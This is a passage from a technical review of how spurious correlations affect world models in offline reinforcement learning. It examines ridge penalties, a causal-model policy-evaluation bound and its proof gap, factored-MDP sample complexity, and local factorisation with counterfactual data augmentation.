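Here the penalty helps the plain model, even when the wipers vary independently. It introduces a systematic error but removes a larger random one, which is the trade-off Hoerl and Kennard recommended. So regularisation (the general name for such penalties) does not cause all of the harm. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, in some settings, a penalty on squared weights also makes a linear model rely less on a spurious feature that appears in only a few training examples. Without a penalty, the plain model's error with independent wipers is about 14 times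 the brake-only model's at either size of log. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the plain model does learn the true rule eventually, but it needs about 200 times as many records to match the brake-only model. On data like the log, it needs only twice as many.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove similar results for linear models with many inputs. They replace the causal part of an input with an unrelated one and keep the spurious part, like pasting a truck over the boat in a photograph but leaving the blue background, and measure how much the model's output still follows the original label. Averaged over the noise in the labels, this measure is zero without a penalty but can be positive with one. Their upper bound on it rises as the causal part comes closer to determining the spurious part. A very large penalty returns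 the measure to zero, as in the worked case.

They also prove that, given enough samples relative to the number of inputs and some conditions on the data, the penalty with the lowest error on new data from the same source lies in a range where reliance on the spurious part is positive and rises as the penalty increases. The background helps predict the label as long as boats keep appearing on blue water. This is a problem for offline reinforcement learning because held-out records from the log are often the only test data available, and tuning the penalty on them will tend to favour some use of the wipers.

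The FOCUS argument therefore holds only under certain conditions. A plain linear model can predict badly under a new policy if the spurious input has little independent variation in the log, and if the records are few or the penalty is large relative to that variation. With many records and a light penalty, the harm disappears unless the inputs are exactly collinear, in which case more data of the same kind doesn't help.

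Leaving out a spurious input isn't always an improvement either. Khani and Liang give an example with fewer records than inputs. The target is 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the only training record has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and a spurious input s = 1. A model without s learns nothing about z₂ and predicts 2z₁. A model with s can fit the record with smaller weights, so it predicts z₁ + s. This prediction is always correct if s = z₁ + 2z₂, but worse than ignoring z₂ if s = z₁ − 2z₂. The spurious input can make up for missing data on the true causes, but only by luck, and only while its relationship to z₁ and z₂ holds. A policy that sets s directly, as a driver sets the wipers, breaks that relationship.

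### What neural networks may add

World models are usually neural networks, often trained with little or no explicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli show why the linear result may not mean that such models are safe with enough data. They study a random features model, a wide network with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights. When the network has many more hidden units than training samples, its predictions approach those of linear ridge regression with an extra penalty, part of which remains even when the explicit penalty is zero. The size of the extra penalty depends on how nonlinear the units are and on the ratio of input dimensions to samples, so it also shrinks as the data grows.

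In a simulation with 800 input dimensions and 2,000 samples, common tanh units produced an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model relied on the spurious features. With nearly linear units, the effective penalty was about 0.005 and the reliance almost vanished. Bombari and Mondelli also trained all the weights of two-layer networks on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. Unlike the linear models, these networks still relied on colour or background when the explicit penalty was close to zero.

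The order in which a network learns patterns may also matter. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network whose correct label depends on whether two yes-or-no inputs differ. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most training examples. The network learns this simpler pattern first, and exponentially fast. Once it fits most examples well, their errors are small, which slows its learning of the true rule. With roughly the number of examples that would be enough to learn the rule without the shortcut, the network is almost always right when the shortcut agrees with the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't.

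That proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. When the share stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule, though it also keeps the shortcut. This resembles the linear case, where a few records of braking without wiping also make a large difference. Unlike in the linear case, though, the network can struggle because the true rule is harder to learn than the shortcut, even when the data clearly distinguishes them.

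Other work on classification links shortcuts to a preference for small weights. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows that linear classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin can depend more on a shortcut than on a feature that predicts the class perfectly, because using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) finds the same pattern of memorising in a synthetic test of larger and smaller models. Very large models did better on average, but on the group of examples each model handled worst, their error rate was around 55 per cent, against 28.5 per cent for the best small model.

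These classification results don't directly apply to a world model that predicts speeds and positions. A classifier can keep widening its margin after it gets every label right, whereas a model trained with squared error has a specific target value for each record. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, note that research on spurious correlations has concentrated on classification, and they provide test sets for continuous prediction.

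The linear analysis can also miss nonlinear shortcuts, including the one in the preprint's own example. Zhu and colleagues describe a toy car whose speed v is constant in the log, so its velocities along the two axes satisfy v_x² + v_y² = v². The sideways velocity v_x then becomes a spurious input for predicting the car's next position along the other axis. But if the car drives in all directions equally often, v_x and v_y have zero correlation. The slope g and the λ of Lemma 4.2 are then both zero, so the linear theory predicts no harm. A neural network could still use v_x to work out the size of v_y, and its predictions would be wrong as soon as the car changed speed.

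## Does removing spurious variables tighten the bound on policy evaluation?

In Theorem 4.5 of their 2022 preprint, Zhu and colleagues turn their prediction bound into a bound on policy evaluation. Removing spurious inputs lowers that bound. But the bound is usually larger than any error that could occur, and its proof has a gap, so the theorem doesn't establish that causal models evaluate policies more accurately. A different argument establishes this for some datasets if the causal parents are known.

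### The theorem

Let V(π) be the real value of a policy π and V̂(π) its value in the world model. The theorem states that

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ 2√2 R_max √ε_π / (1−γ)² + γ R_max S_max / (2(1−γ)²) × [ n_s ε_c + (1 + g_max) λ_max n_s(n_s + n_a) R_spu ].

The first term, the shift term, depends on how far π departs from the data-collecting policy π_D. R_max is the largest reward, and ε_π is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite when π sometimes takes an action that π_D never takes in that state.

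The second term, the model term, covers prediction errors. There are n_s state variables, with absolute values of at most S_max, and n_a action variables. The noise in each prediction is at most ε_c, and λ_max and g_max are the largest ridge weight and slope of any spurious variable. The spurious density R_spu is the share of all possible inputs that are spurious:

R_spu = (number of spurious inputs, added up over all predictors) / (n_s(n_s + n_a)).

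A plain model of the toy car has 18 inputs, seven of which are parents. If the other 11 are all correlated with parents in the log, R_spu is 11/18, or about 0.61. R_spu is 0 for a causal model.

The formula multiplies R_spu by n_s(n_s + n_a), which turns the density back into a count. Take R_max = S_max = g_max = 1, γ = 0.9, no noise and the weight of 0.33 from the earlier worked case. Each spurious input then adds about 30 to the bound, and all 11 add about 328. (As with the prediction bound, adding the same amount for every input overstates the harm.)

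### The proof

The proof compares π with π_D, first in reality and then in the model:

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ |V(π) − V(π_D)| + |V(π_D) − V̂(π_D)| + |V̂(π_D) − V̂(π)|.

The middle part is the model's error for the data-collecting policy. The outer parts are the effects of switching policy, one in the real environment and the other in the model. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) uses the same split, but for methods that continue to collect data and keep each new policy close to the one that collected it.

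Zhu and colleagues bound the outer parts using lemmas from *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020). If the two policies' action probabilities differ by an average total variation distance of δ, their discounted visits to states and actions differ by at most δ/(1−γ), because one different action can lead to different states from then on. Their values differ by at most 2R_max/(1−γ) times the difference in visits. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most √(ε_π/2). Each outer part is therefore at most √2 R_max √ε_π/(1−γ)², and together they make up the shift term.

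In the middle part, the policy is the same and only the transitions differ. The visits then differ by at most γ/(1−γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states, averaged over the states and actions that π_D visits in the real environment. Finally, Zhu and colleagues replace the gap between distributions with the sum of their prediction bounds, one for each state variable.

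### A bound of 28 on an error of at most 10

The calculations from here on are new unless a source is named. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε_π = 0.01, the shift term is 2√2 × 0.1/0.01, or about 28. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, so the evaluation error cannot exceed 10 either.

An ε_π of 0.01 is a small change of policy, such as when the logged driver brakes 50 per cent of the time in some state and the new driver brakes 57 per cent of the time. The shift term is below the largest possible value only if ε_π is less than (1−γ)²/8. That limits the new driver to braking less than about 52.5 per cent of the time at γ = 0.9, and less than about 50.25 per cent at γ = 0.99. If the new driver always brakes in that state, the shift term is about 235 at γ = 0.9.

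The constant is also inconsistent. The lemmas allow rewards from −R_max to R_max and give a model term twice as large as the theorem's. Halving it is correct if rewards run from 0 to R_max, but then the shift term should be halved too, to about 14, which is still too large to be useful.

For the toy car, removing all the spurious inputs lowers the theorem's bound from about 356 to 28, but the error can't exceed 10 anyway, so neither bound is informative.

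The shift term also stays the same if the model is perfect. Switching policy then has exactly the same effect in the model as in reality, so the two effects should cancel. The split instead adds their absolute values, so it can rank models in the wrong order. The rainy-day log again provides an example, with a new policy that only wipes, a starting speed of 3 and a reward of 1 for being at rest one step later. Ignoring discounting, the parts are as follows.

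| Model | Effect of the switch in reality | Error for the logged driver | Effect of the switch in the model | Sum of the parts | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule (braking slows the car) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wiper rule (wiping slows the car) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The correct model has the larger sum because it correctly predicts that the new policy will fail.

### Errors on the wrong visits

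The model term has a different problem, because it averages the prediction error over π_D's visits, where the spurious correlation holds and a plain model predicts well. In the ridge example with a penalty of 0.01, the plain model's excess error was 0.034 on data distributed like the log and 0.47 when the wipers varied independently. Only the 0.034 belongs in the middle part of the split, but if the inputs range from −3 to 3, Zhu and colleagues insert a prediction bound of about 2.0, nearly 60 times as large.

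An upper bound remains valid when an input is overestimated, but here the overestimate creates most of the causal model's apparent advantage. With the actual errors, the comparison would be 0.034 for the plain model against 0.010 for the brake-only model. With a penalty of 0.1, it would be 0.067 against 0.091, so a sharper version of the theorem would favour the plain model, even though that model is far worse for a new driver who uses the wipers independently.

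Spurious variables therefore harm the evaluation of a new policy through the outer two parts of the split, which together make up the gap between the real effect of switching policy and the effect the model predicts. The theorem bounds both parts with the shift term, which is the same for every model, regardless of its inputs. In the rainy-day log, nobody uses the wipers without braking, so ε_π is infinite for a policy that does, and the theorem gives no bound.

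Measuring error on the states and actions the dataset visits is at least practical, whereas the largest error over all states and actions is hard to assess, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* explains. The lemma also suits its original purpose. Xu and colleagues used it to compare training a model by ordinary one-step prediction with training it by an adversarial method, and their experiments evaluated the data-collecting policy itself. Both outer parts of the bound are zero when the policy doesn't change. Causal models, however, are mainly meant for predicting performance under a changed policy.

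### Distances between predictions

The gap in the proof is in its last step, which uses the distance between two predicted values where the lemma requires the distance between two probability distributions over next states. The first distance might be in metres, but the second has no units.

A parked car shows how this can fail. Its front wheels are exactly on a stop line, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step it isn't past the line. The real car stays still, but in the model it creeps forward one centimetre per step. At γ = 0.9 the real value is 10 and the model's value is 1, so the error is 9. Measured in metres, the inserted distance gives a bound of 45 × 0.01 = 0.45, which is false because the error is larger. Measured in centimetres, it gives 45. The correct total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because the model never predicts the right position.

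To take account of how close a wrong prediction is, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic predictions it is simply the gap between them, as Yu and colleagues point out in the MOPO paper. The Wasserstein distance would repair the proof if the value function were Lipschitz, meaning that the values of two states never differ by more than a constant L times the distance between the states. For deterministic transitions, the middle part of the split would then be at most

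γL/(1−γ) × (average gap between predicted and real next states).

Because the average is over π_D's real visits, L must be a Lipschitz constant for the value of π_D in the model. The units now cancel, since L is in reward per metre. The parked-car example doesn't contradict this version of the bound, because the car's value jumps at the line and so no finite L exists.

L can be large even when the rewards and transitions are smooth. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) shows that, for the optimal value function, L is at most K_R/(1−γK_T), where K_R and K_T are the Lipschitz constants of the reward (or cost) and the transitions. With K_R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 10 if K_T = 1 and 100 if K_T = 1.1, and the formula gives no limit if K_T is above about 1.11. With L = 10, the repaired bound is 90 times the prediction gap. Asadi and colleagues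 derive the same factor of 90 differently for K_R = K_T = 1, but they require the error to be small for every state and action.

Fan and Ramadge doubt that value functions are usually Lipschitz. A small push to a robot's leg can determine whether it falls, and a fall greatly reduces future reward.

Another repair is to assume noise, which fits the preprint's linear setting. Suppose the real and predicted next speeds both have normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation σ. If their averages differ by δ, the total variation distance is at most about 0.4δ/σ. The lemma then applies with no assumption about the value function. The bound becomes useless as σ approaches zero, as expected from the parked car example.

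The theorem handles noise differently. It includes the noise bound ε_c as a prediction error, because the prediction theorem compares a prediction with the noisy outcome. The policy lemma compares the model with the real transition probabilities, so a perfect model of a noisy environment has no error there. (The proof also multiplies ε_c by S_max, which the prediction theorem doesn't do.)

### The authors' case

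Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory takes the true causal structure as given, while in practice it has to be learned from data. They leave a bound for learned structures to future work. The density R_spu counts only unnecessary inputs, so it can't detect missing ones. For example, a speed predictor with no inputs has no spurious inputs, but it omits the brake, which affects speed. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that every predictor's inputs include all the causes of its target. The abstract of the 2025 journal version doesn't mention a bound for learned structures.

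They also argue, independently of the theorem, that a wrong causal relation can lead to terrible decisions even where spurious variables add no prediction error. Their rooster example illustrates this. Suppose three mornings in ten are sunny, each sunny morning earns a reward of 1, and the rooster crows on exactly those mornings. If a policy makes the rooster crow every morning, a model that predicts sun from crowing gives the policy a value of 10 at γ = 0.9. Its true value is 3, because crowing doesn't cause sun.

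Zhu and colleagues call crowing on a sunless morning an unreachable state. They must mean unreachable under the policy that produced the data, because a state that no policy could reach could not mislead a planner. A planner that can force the rooster to crow can reach this state, and the model is wrong there. The example shows a real danger, but it also exposes the weakness of Theorem 4.5. The model error on the logged visits is zero, so the whole error of 7 falls under the shift term, which is infinite here and would be infinite for a causal model too.

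Lin, Ding and colleagues (2024), who proposed the later causal method *BECAUSE*, similarly observe that offline methods can perform poorly despite accurate predictions. They attribute this mainly to confounders in the data.

### A sound comparison

A sound comparison has to measure both models' errors on the states and actions that the evaluated policy visits. The simulation lemma does this and needs no shift term. The ridge example again uses a penalty of 0.01, with γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. We assume both models have the right noise and predict everything except speed perfectly. Converting the excess errors with the noise formula gives these bounds on the evaluation error, which can't exceed 10.

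| Policy being evaluated | Plain model | Brake-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses brake and wipers as in the log | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Uses brake and wipers independently | 34 | 0.7 |

As expected, the causal model now has an advantage under the new policy, and its bound is small enough to be informative. A known structure can help in this way because, for each predictor, the log has to cover only that predictor's parents.

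But these are only upper bounds, and the actual errors can rank the models differently. With a penalty of 1, the plain model gives the brake and the wipers a weight of about 0.33 each, and the brake-only model gives the brake 0.5. If a driver applies one unit of brake and one unit of wipers, the true loss of speed is 1. The plain model predicts 0.67 and the brake-only model 0.5, so the model with the spurious input is closer. If the driver uses only the wipers, the brake-only model is closer because it correctly predicts no loss of speed.

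Proving that the causal method has an advantage requires showing that its error is below a lower bound on the plain method's error. The rainy-day log allows this because two different cars could have produced it. In one, the brake slows the car and the wiper switch does not affect its speed. In the other, the wires are swapped, so the wiper switch slows the car. The logged driver always uses both controls together, so the logs are identical. With the same starting speed and reward as before, the policy that uses only the wiper switch is worth 0 in the first car and 1 in the second.

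A method with only the log must give the same estimate for both cars, so its error is ½ or more for at least one of them, however many records it has. A method that is also given the true parents of speed can evaluate the policy exactly for both. This result compares errors rather than bounds, and it needs no assumption about smoothness or noise. It does require that the two controls never vary separately in the log and that the parents are known from some other source. A causal method that had to learn the parents from the same log couldn't distinguish the two cars either.

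## How much data and coverage does a known structure save?

A learner that knows the parents of each next-state variable can evaluate some policies that it could not evaluate from any amount of logged data alone, as the two cars with swapped wires showed. Knowing the parents also reduces how much data the learner needs in cases where more data would be enough. Uehara and Sun prove an offline bound that covers both effects, building on older work about learners that collect their own data.

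### Counting parameters instead of states

Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion joint states, so a method that must visit each state several times is impractical. Kearns and Koller (1999), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, showed that a learner given the correct dependency graph doesn't need to visit every state. They describe a robot whose next location depends on its position, velocity and orientation, but not on what it is carrying or how much paper is in the printer. Data on how the robot moves when the printer is full therefore applies equally well when the printer is empty.

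An earlier algorithm, E³, treated a state as known once it had visited that state often enough to estimate what happens next. Kearns and Koller's version instead keeps a count for each setting of each variable's parents. If a count that applies to the current state is too low, the learner acts, which raises the count. Once all the counts for the current state are high enough, it uses its model to plan a route either to high reward or to settings it hasn't learned. The number of steps it needs to get close to the best possible reward grows polynomially with the number of parameters in the model, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of states. The result assumes that the learner has the graph, but not the probabilities, and a separate program for planning.

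*Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) measures regret, the total reward a learner loses relative to the best policy while it is still learning. Its example is a production line of m machines, each with K possible conditions, in which only a machine's direct neighbours can influence it within one time step. Ten machines with three conditions each have 59,049 joint states, but one machine and its two neighbours have only 27. Any algorithm meant to work in every decision process will, in some process with S states and A actions, have regret on the order of √(SAT) after T steps. The paper's two algorithms use the graph of which variables influence which, and their regret is on the order of τm√(JKT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where τ is the length of an episode and J is the number of settings of one variable's parents (27 in the example, leaving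 out the action).

These results concern online learning, where a learner can collect data on settings missing from its records. An offline learner has only a fixed dataset, so its error bound has to include that dataset's coverage.

### One fit per variable

Uehara and Sun adapt their pessimistic method to an environment with d state variables whose parents are known. Each variable has |O| possible values, and there are |A| actions.

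The learner first fits a separate predictor for each variable by maximum likelihood. For discrete variables, this means counting how often each next value followed each combination of parent values and action. The learner then keeps every model whose i-th predictor has an average squared total variation distance of at most ξᵢ from the fitted one, with a separate limit for each variable. Finally, it picks the policy with the best worst-case value across these models. The separate limits are the important change from the general method, which limits only the error in the whole next state and therefore needs a coverage coefficient that compares whole states.

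The probability table for variable i has

Lᵢ = |A| × |O|^(1 + number of parents)

entries, and L is the sum of these over all d variables. Theorem 5 states that, with high probability, the learned policy's loss relative to a comparator π* is at most a constant times

(1−γ)⁻² × √( d × C_f × L × log(…) / n ).

The logarithm contains n, L, d and the chosen confidence level. C_f is the per-factor concentrability coefficient. For each variable, every combination of a parent setting and an action has a ratio, which is its share of the comparator's visits divided by its share of the dataset. C_f is the largest of these ratios across all variables.

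By the pessimism argument and the simulation lemma, the loss is at most (1−γ)⁻² times the error of the kept model that gives the comparator its lowest value, averaged over the comparator's visits. That error is at most the sum of the errors of the d predictors. Each predictor takes only its variable's parents and the action as input, so we need only the ratio for those inputs to convert its average error from the dataset's visits to the comparator's. For variable i, the converted error is at most √(C_f ξᵢ). The limits ξᵢ are proportional to Lᵢ/n, apart from a logarithm. The extra d in the theorem appears because the sum of the d square roots √ξᵢ is at most √(d × the sum of the ξᵢ).

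C_f never exceeds the joint coefficient C, which compares full states and actions. If the comparator's share of every full state and action is at most C times the dataset's, the same limit holds for each parent setting, because its share is the sum of the shares of all the full states and actions that contain it. The proof also works with the comparator's average ratio instead of the largest, so a thinly covered combination does little harm if the comparator rarely uses it.

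### Ten yes-or-no variables

Suppose the state has ten yes-or-no variables with two parents each, and there are four actions. Each predictor's table has 4 × 2³ = 32 entries, so L is 10 × 32 = 320. A full transition table has an entry for every combination of current state, action and next state, which is 1,024 × 4 × 1,024, or about 4.2 million entries.

Suppose also that the dataset covers all state-action pairs equally, while the comparator always stays in one state and takes one action. That state-action pair makes up 1/4,096 of the dataset, so the joint coefficient is 4,096. Two parents have only four settings, so each combination of a setting and an action makes up 1/16 of the dataset, and C_f is 16.

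The table adds a plain model that predicts each variable separately but takes all ten variables as input. Theorem 5 also covers this model if we count every variable as a parent. The "product" is the coefficient times the number of entries, multiplied again by d = 10 for the two models with separate predictors. The last column is a new estimate of the average total variation error in the comparator's state after a million records, assuming each next value is a fair coin flip.

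| Model | Entries | Coefficient | Product in the bound | Error with a million records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 4,194,304 | 4,096 | 17 billion | at least 0.76 |
| Separate predictors, all inputs | 81,920 | 4,096 | 3.4 billion | at most 0.26 |
| Separate predictors, parents only | 320 | 16 | 51,200 | at most 0.016 |

The number of records needed for a given guarantee is proportional to the product. Under these bounds, the full table needs about 335,000 times as many records as the factored model. Most of that difference comes from the choice of inputs, since the plain model with separate predictors still needs 65,536 times as many records as the factored model.

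The advantage appears smaller in the last column. With a million records, the learner has about 244 examples of the comparator's exact state and action, but 62,500 examples of each combination of two parents and an action. The plain model with separate predictors therefore has 16 times the error and needs 256 times as many records to remove the difference, a large saving but far below 65,536.

The theorem gives the higher figure because ξᵢ limits only a predictor's average error over the dataset. A model can stay within this limit even if all its error falls on the one combination that the comparator uses. The bound therefore grows with both the number of entries and the coefficient, although the learner's accuracy for that combination depends mainly on how many records contain it.

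A sharper analysis can lower the data requirement for full tables. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) studies full tables when the goal is the long-run average reward. Its algorithm subtracts a separate penalty for each state-action pair, which shrinks as records of that pair accumulate. The amount of data it needs grows with the number of states S, whereas Uehara and Sun's bound for full tables grows with S²|A|. If the same rate applied to the example, the full table's product would drop from 17 billion to about 4 million, only 82 times the factored model's. This comparison instead favors the full table, because the factored bound could probably be sharper too.

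Zurek and colleagues also show that a dataset can be inadequate even if it covers the state where the comparator policy eventually settles. When the goal is to maximize average reward, the learner also needs some data from the states the comparator passes through on the way, even though these account for none of its long-run visits.

None of these products is a realistic sample size. If the constant and the logarithm in Theorem 5 are both 1 and γ is 0.9, limiting the loss to 1 out of a possible 10 takes 512 million records for a factored model with only 320 entries. The theorem is more useful for showing how the amount of data needed grows.

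### Two variables that always agree

The saving in coverage matters most when the dataset contains a strong correlation. Suppose two of the ten variables usually agree in the dataset, everything else varies evenly, and the comparator is always in a state where the two differ. The effect on the coefficient depends on whether some next-state variable has both as parents.

| How often the two differ in the data | Joint coefficient | Per-factor, no shared child | Per-factor, shared child |
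|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 4,096 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 per cent of the time | 204,800 | 16 | 800 |
| Never | infinite | 16 | infinite |

If no predictor takes both variables as input, their correlation has no effect on C_f. Each predictor uses at most one of them, and that variable still takes both its values equally often. The known structure makes the spurious correlation harmless because the learner never has to separate the two variables' effects, which it couldn't do from this dataset.

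If a predictor takes both variables as inputs, knowing the structure doesn't make up for poor coverage, because knowing that both are parents doesn't show what happens when they disagree. If they disagree in 1 per cent of the data, the learner needs 50 times as much data as with an even spread, and if they never disagree, the bound gives no guarantee.

Every predictor in Uehara and Sun's formula takes the whole action as input, so with the rainy-day log, a policy that wipes without braking has an infinite C_f even though the learner knows all the state parents. A small extension uses Osband and Van Roy's definition, which lets each predictor use only some of the action variables. The offline proof still works because it needs only the ratio for each predictor's own inputs. Under this definition, no predictor uses both the brake and the wiper switch, so the coefficient is finite as long as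 the log covers each predictor's inputs.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of sample-size results, warns that a simple structure can't make up for poor coverage. In its example, an offline linear model has only five features, but a coverage coefficient of 10,000 makes the bound vacuous. Factored models can partly avoid this problem because their structure lowers the coefficient. But the warning applies in full when the data lack a combination of values within a single set of parents.

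### What the saving depends on

The guarantee requires a correct graph. Extra parents only raise L and C_f, but a missing parent can exclude the true model from the candidates, and then the theorem no longer applies.

The variables must also have few possible values. If each of the ten variables had 10 values instead of two, L would be 40,000 and C_f, for evenly spread data, would be 400. With 100 values, as when a program sorts each of a robot's joint angles into 100 bins, L would be 40 million and C_f would be 40,000. The product in the bound would then be about 900 times as large as that of the full table in the yes-or-no example. Adding parents also increases both L and C_f. Five parents per yes-or-no variable would raise L from 320 to 2,560 and C_f from 16 to 128.

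Computation is a separate obstacle, because the worst-case search is slow and planning is hard even if the learner knows the environment exactly. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* notes that the computation needed for an exact solution can grow exponentially with the size of the factored description. This is why Kearns and Koller, like Osband and Van Roy, leave planning to a separate program.

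A factored environment need not have factored values. Suppose the ten variables form a ring in which each variable's parents are itself and the variable before it, and the reward depends on only one variable. The expected reward one step ahead depends on two variables, two steps ahead on three, and nine steps ahead on all ten. A policy's value adds up these rewards, so both the value and the best action can depend on the whole state in a complicated way. Uehara and Sun take this as a reason to learn a model of the environment, where the structure is simple, rather than estimate values directly.

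Approximating the value function sometimes helps. Koller and Parr (1999), in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs*, observe that a value function is often close to a sum of terms that each depend on only a few variables. Their algorithm repeatedly computes values one step further ahead and replaces the result with the nearest such sum. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time without a separate planner, but requires the value function to be exactly a weighted sum of suitable local terms.

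Uehara and Sun offer another way to avoid the worst-case search. Their algorithm draws a model from the posterior (the distribution over models given the data), improves the policy slightly in that model, and repeats with a new draw. The sampled models disagree where data is sparse, so the policy can't keep exploiting the same error. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it holds only on average over environments drawn from the prior. The algorithm also requires sampling from the posterior, which may itself be difficult.

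### Leaving out variables that don't affect the reward

C_f takes the largest ratio over all the variables, including those that don't affect the reward. Suppose the wipers are never on in dry weather in the car's log. Rain and the wiper switch are both parents of the windscreen's wetness, so a policy that uses the wipers in dry weather has an infinite C_f, even if the reward depends only on speed.

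Zhou (2024), in *Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studies a way to ignore such variables. The state has a relevant part, which determines the reward, and an irrelevant part. The relevant part may influence the irrelevant part, but not the other way round. In Zhou's example, steering a boat makes ripples that follow their own dynamics and affect neither the boat nor the reward. Predicting the whole next state requires all the variables, but Zhou proves that the best policy needs only the relevant ones.

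Zhou's method doesn't build a world model. It estimates the value of each action with a linear formula, working backward from the last time step. At each step, it predicts the reward from all the variables using the lasso, a form of regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. It discards the variables whose weights fall below a threshold and fits the action values by ordinary least squares on the rest. With k relevant variables out of d, the main part of the bound on the loss over T steps is proportional to

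T × √( k × log(2d) / n ).

The amount of data needed therefore grows slowly as irrelevant variables are added. If k stays the same, going from 50 variables to 5,000 roughly doubles the logarithm, and so the data needed.

Zhou argues that errors can build up when the lasso is applied directly to the action values, a more obvious approach that Hao and colleagues took in 2021. If the lasso wrongly keeps an irrelevant variable at the last step, that variable becomes part of the value to be predicted at the step before. Many other variables may help predict the irrelevant one, so the lasso may keep those too. The reward doesn't contain these accumulated errors, so it is a safer guide to which variables matter.

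Zhou compared the two approaches in a simulation with 50 state variables, 10 of them relevant, and two actions. With small samples, filtering by reward reduced the mean squared error of the estimated values about tenfold. The two approaches found the relevant variables about equally often, but the direct approach also kept many irrelevant ones. The simulated environment had exactly the structure that Zhou's method assumes, so the results don't show how well the method works with other structures.

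Those assumptions are strong because they require the rewards and transitions to be linear in known features and every relevant variable to have a clear effect on the immediate reward. If a car is rewarded for its position, for example, its speed affects only later rewards, so the filter would wrongly discard speed.

The data must also let the regression separate the effects of the features in any small group. This rules out a log in which two features are always equal, even if one of them is irrelevant. A learner with a known graph can still use such a log if no predictor uses both features, but a method that must find the relevant features from the log cannot tell which of the two is relevant.

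### A short list of value functions

Many other offline methods also estimate action values without building a world model. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove that even with good coverage and a short list of candidate value functions, one of them correct, a learner can still need further knowledge of the environment's structure.

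In the counterexample, the learner has only four candidate value functions, and the coverage coefficient of the best policy is at most 2. The candidates also satisfy Bellman completeness, a common technical condition which means that computing the values one step earlier from any candidate gives a function that is also one of the four.

The environment has many intermediate states, divided into groups A and B. From the initial state, one action leads to a random member of A and the other to a random member of B. The final action that appears in the log is the best one after group B, but the best one after group A never appears. The learner should therefore try to reach group B, but the action that leads there is unknown. The candidate value functions don't help identify it, because every intermediate state has the same value under the best policy.

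The dataset consists of separate transitions, so the learner can connect the two halves of a path only if the same intermediate state appears twice, once as the destination of an initial action and once as the start of the next transition. As in the birthday problem, this takes on the order of √S records when there are S states. The two initial actions also have slightly different average rewards, which would eventually reveal the answer, but the difference can be arbitrarily small. A learner with a fixed number of records will therefore fail if the environment has enough states.

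The counterexample is consistent with Uehara and Sun's general guarantee, which depends on the number of candidate models. It has a different model for every way of dividing the intermediate states into two groups, and the logarithm of the number of models grows in proportion to the number of states. If the dataset instead recorded each state's group as a separate variable, and the learner knew that only the initial action determines the group, a factored model could learn which action leads to group B from a few records, however many intermediate states there were.

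## What if the structure changes from state to state?

The savings in the last section require one graph that has few arrows and is correct in every state. Many environments don't have such a graph. For example, two pucks sliding on a table move independently until they collide, and then each puck's next velocity depends on both pucks. A graph that is correct in every state needs arrows from each puck to the other, even if they rarely collide.

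Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, argue that the structure normally does change from state to state. An arrow belongs in the graph if there is any situation, however unlikely, in which changing one variable directly changes the other. By that standard, most graphs contain all or nearly all possible arrows, and a factored model built on such a graph has little advantage over an unfactored one.

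Their alternative is local factorisation, which divides the states and actions into regions and gives each region L its own graph:

P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ Pᵢᴸ(s′[i] | parents of variable i in L), for (s, a) in L.

Restricting the graph to one region can remove arrows but never adds any. The pucks' graph has two unconnected parts except when the pucks touch, which connects the parts. A function called a mask takes a state and an action and returns the graph that applies there.

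### Swapping parts of recorded transitions

Pitis and colleagues use local factorisation to make new training data. Their method, CoDA (counterfactual data augmentation), takes two recorded transitions in which the same parts are independent and swaps one of those parts between them.

Suppose the pucks slide along a 100-centimetre track, the learner's action is a push on puck A, and pucks more than 10 centimetres apart don't affect each other. The table gives positions in centimetres before and after one step. The state also includes puck B's velocity, which moves with its position.

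| Transition | Puck A | Push on A | Puck B | Gap at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | 20 → 25 | 5 | 80 → 75 | 60 |
| Record 2 | 50 → 52 | 2 | 95 → 95 | 45 |
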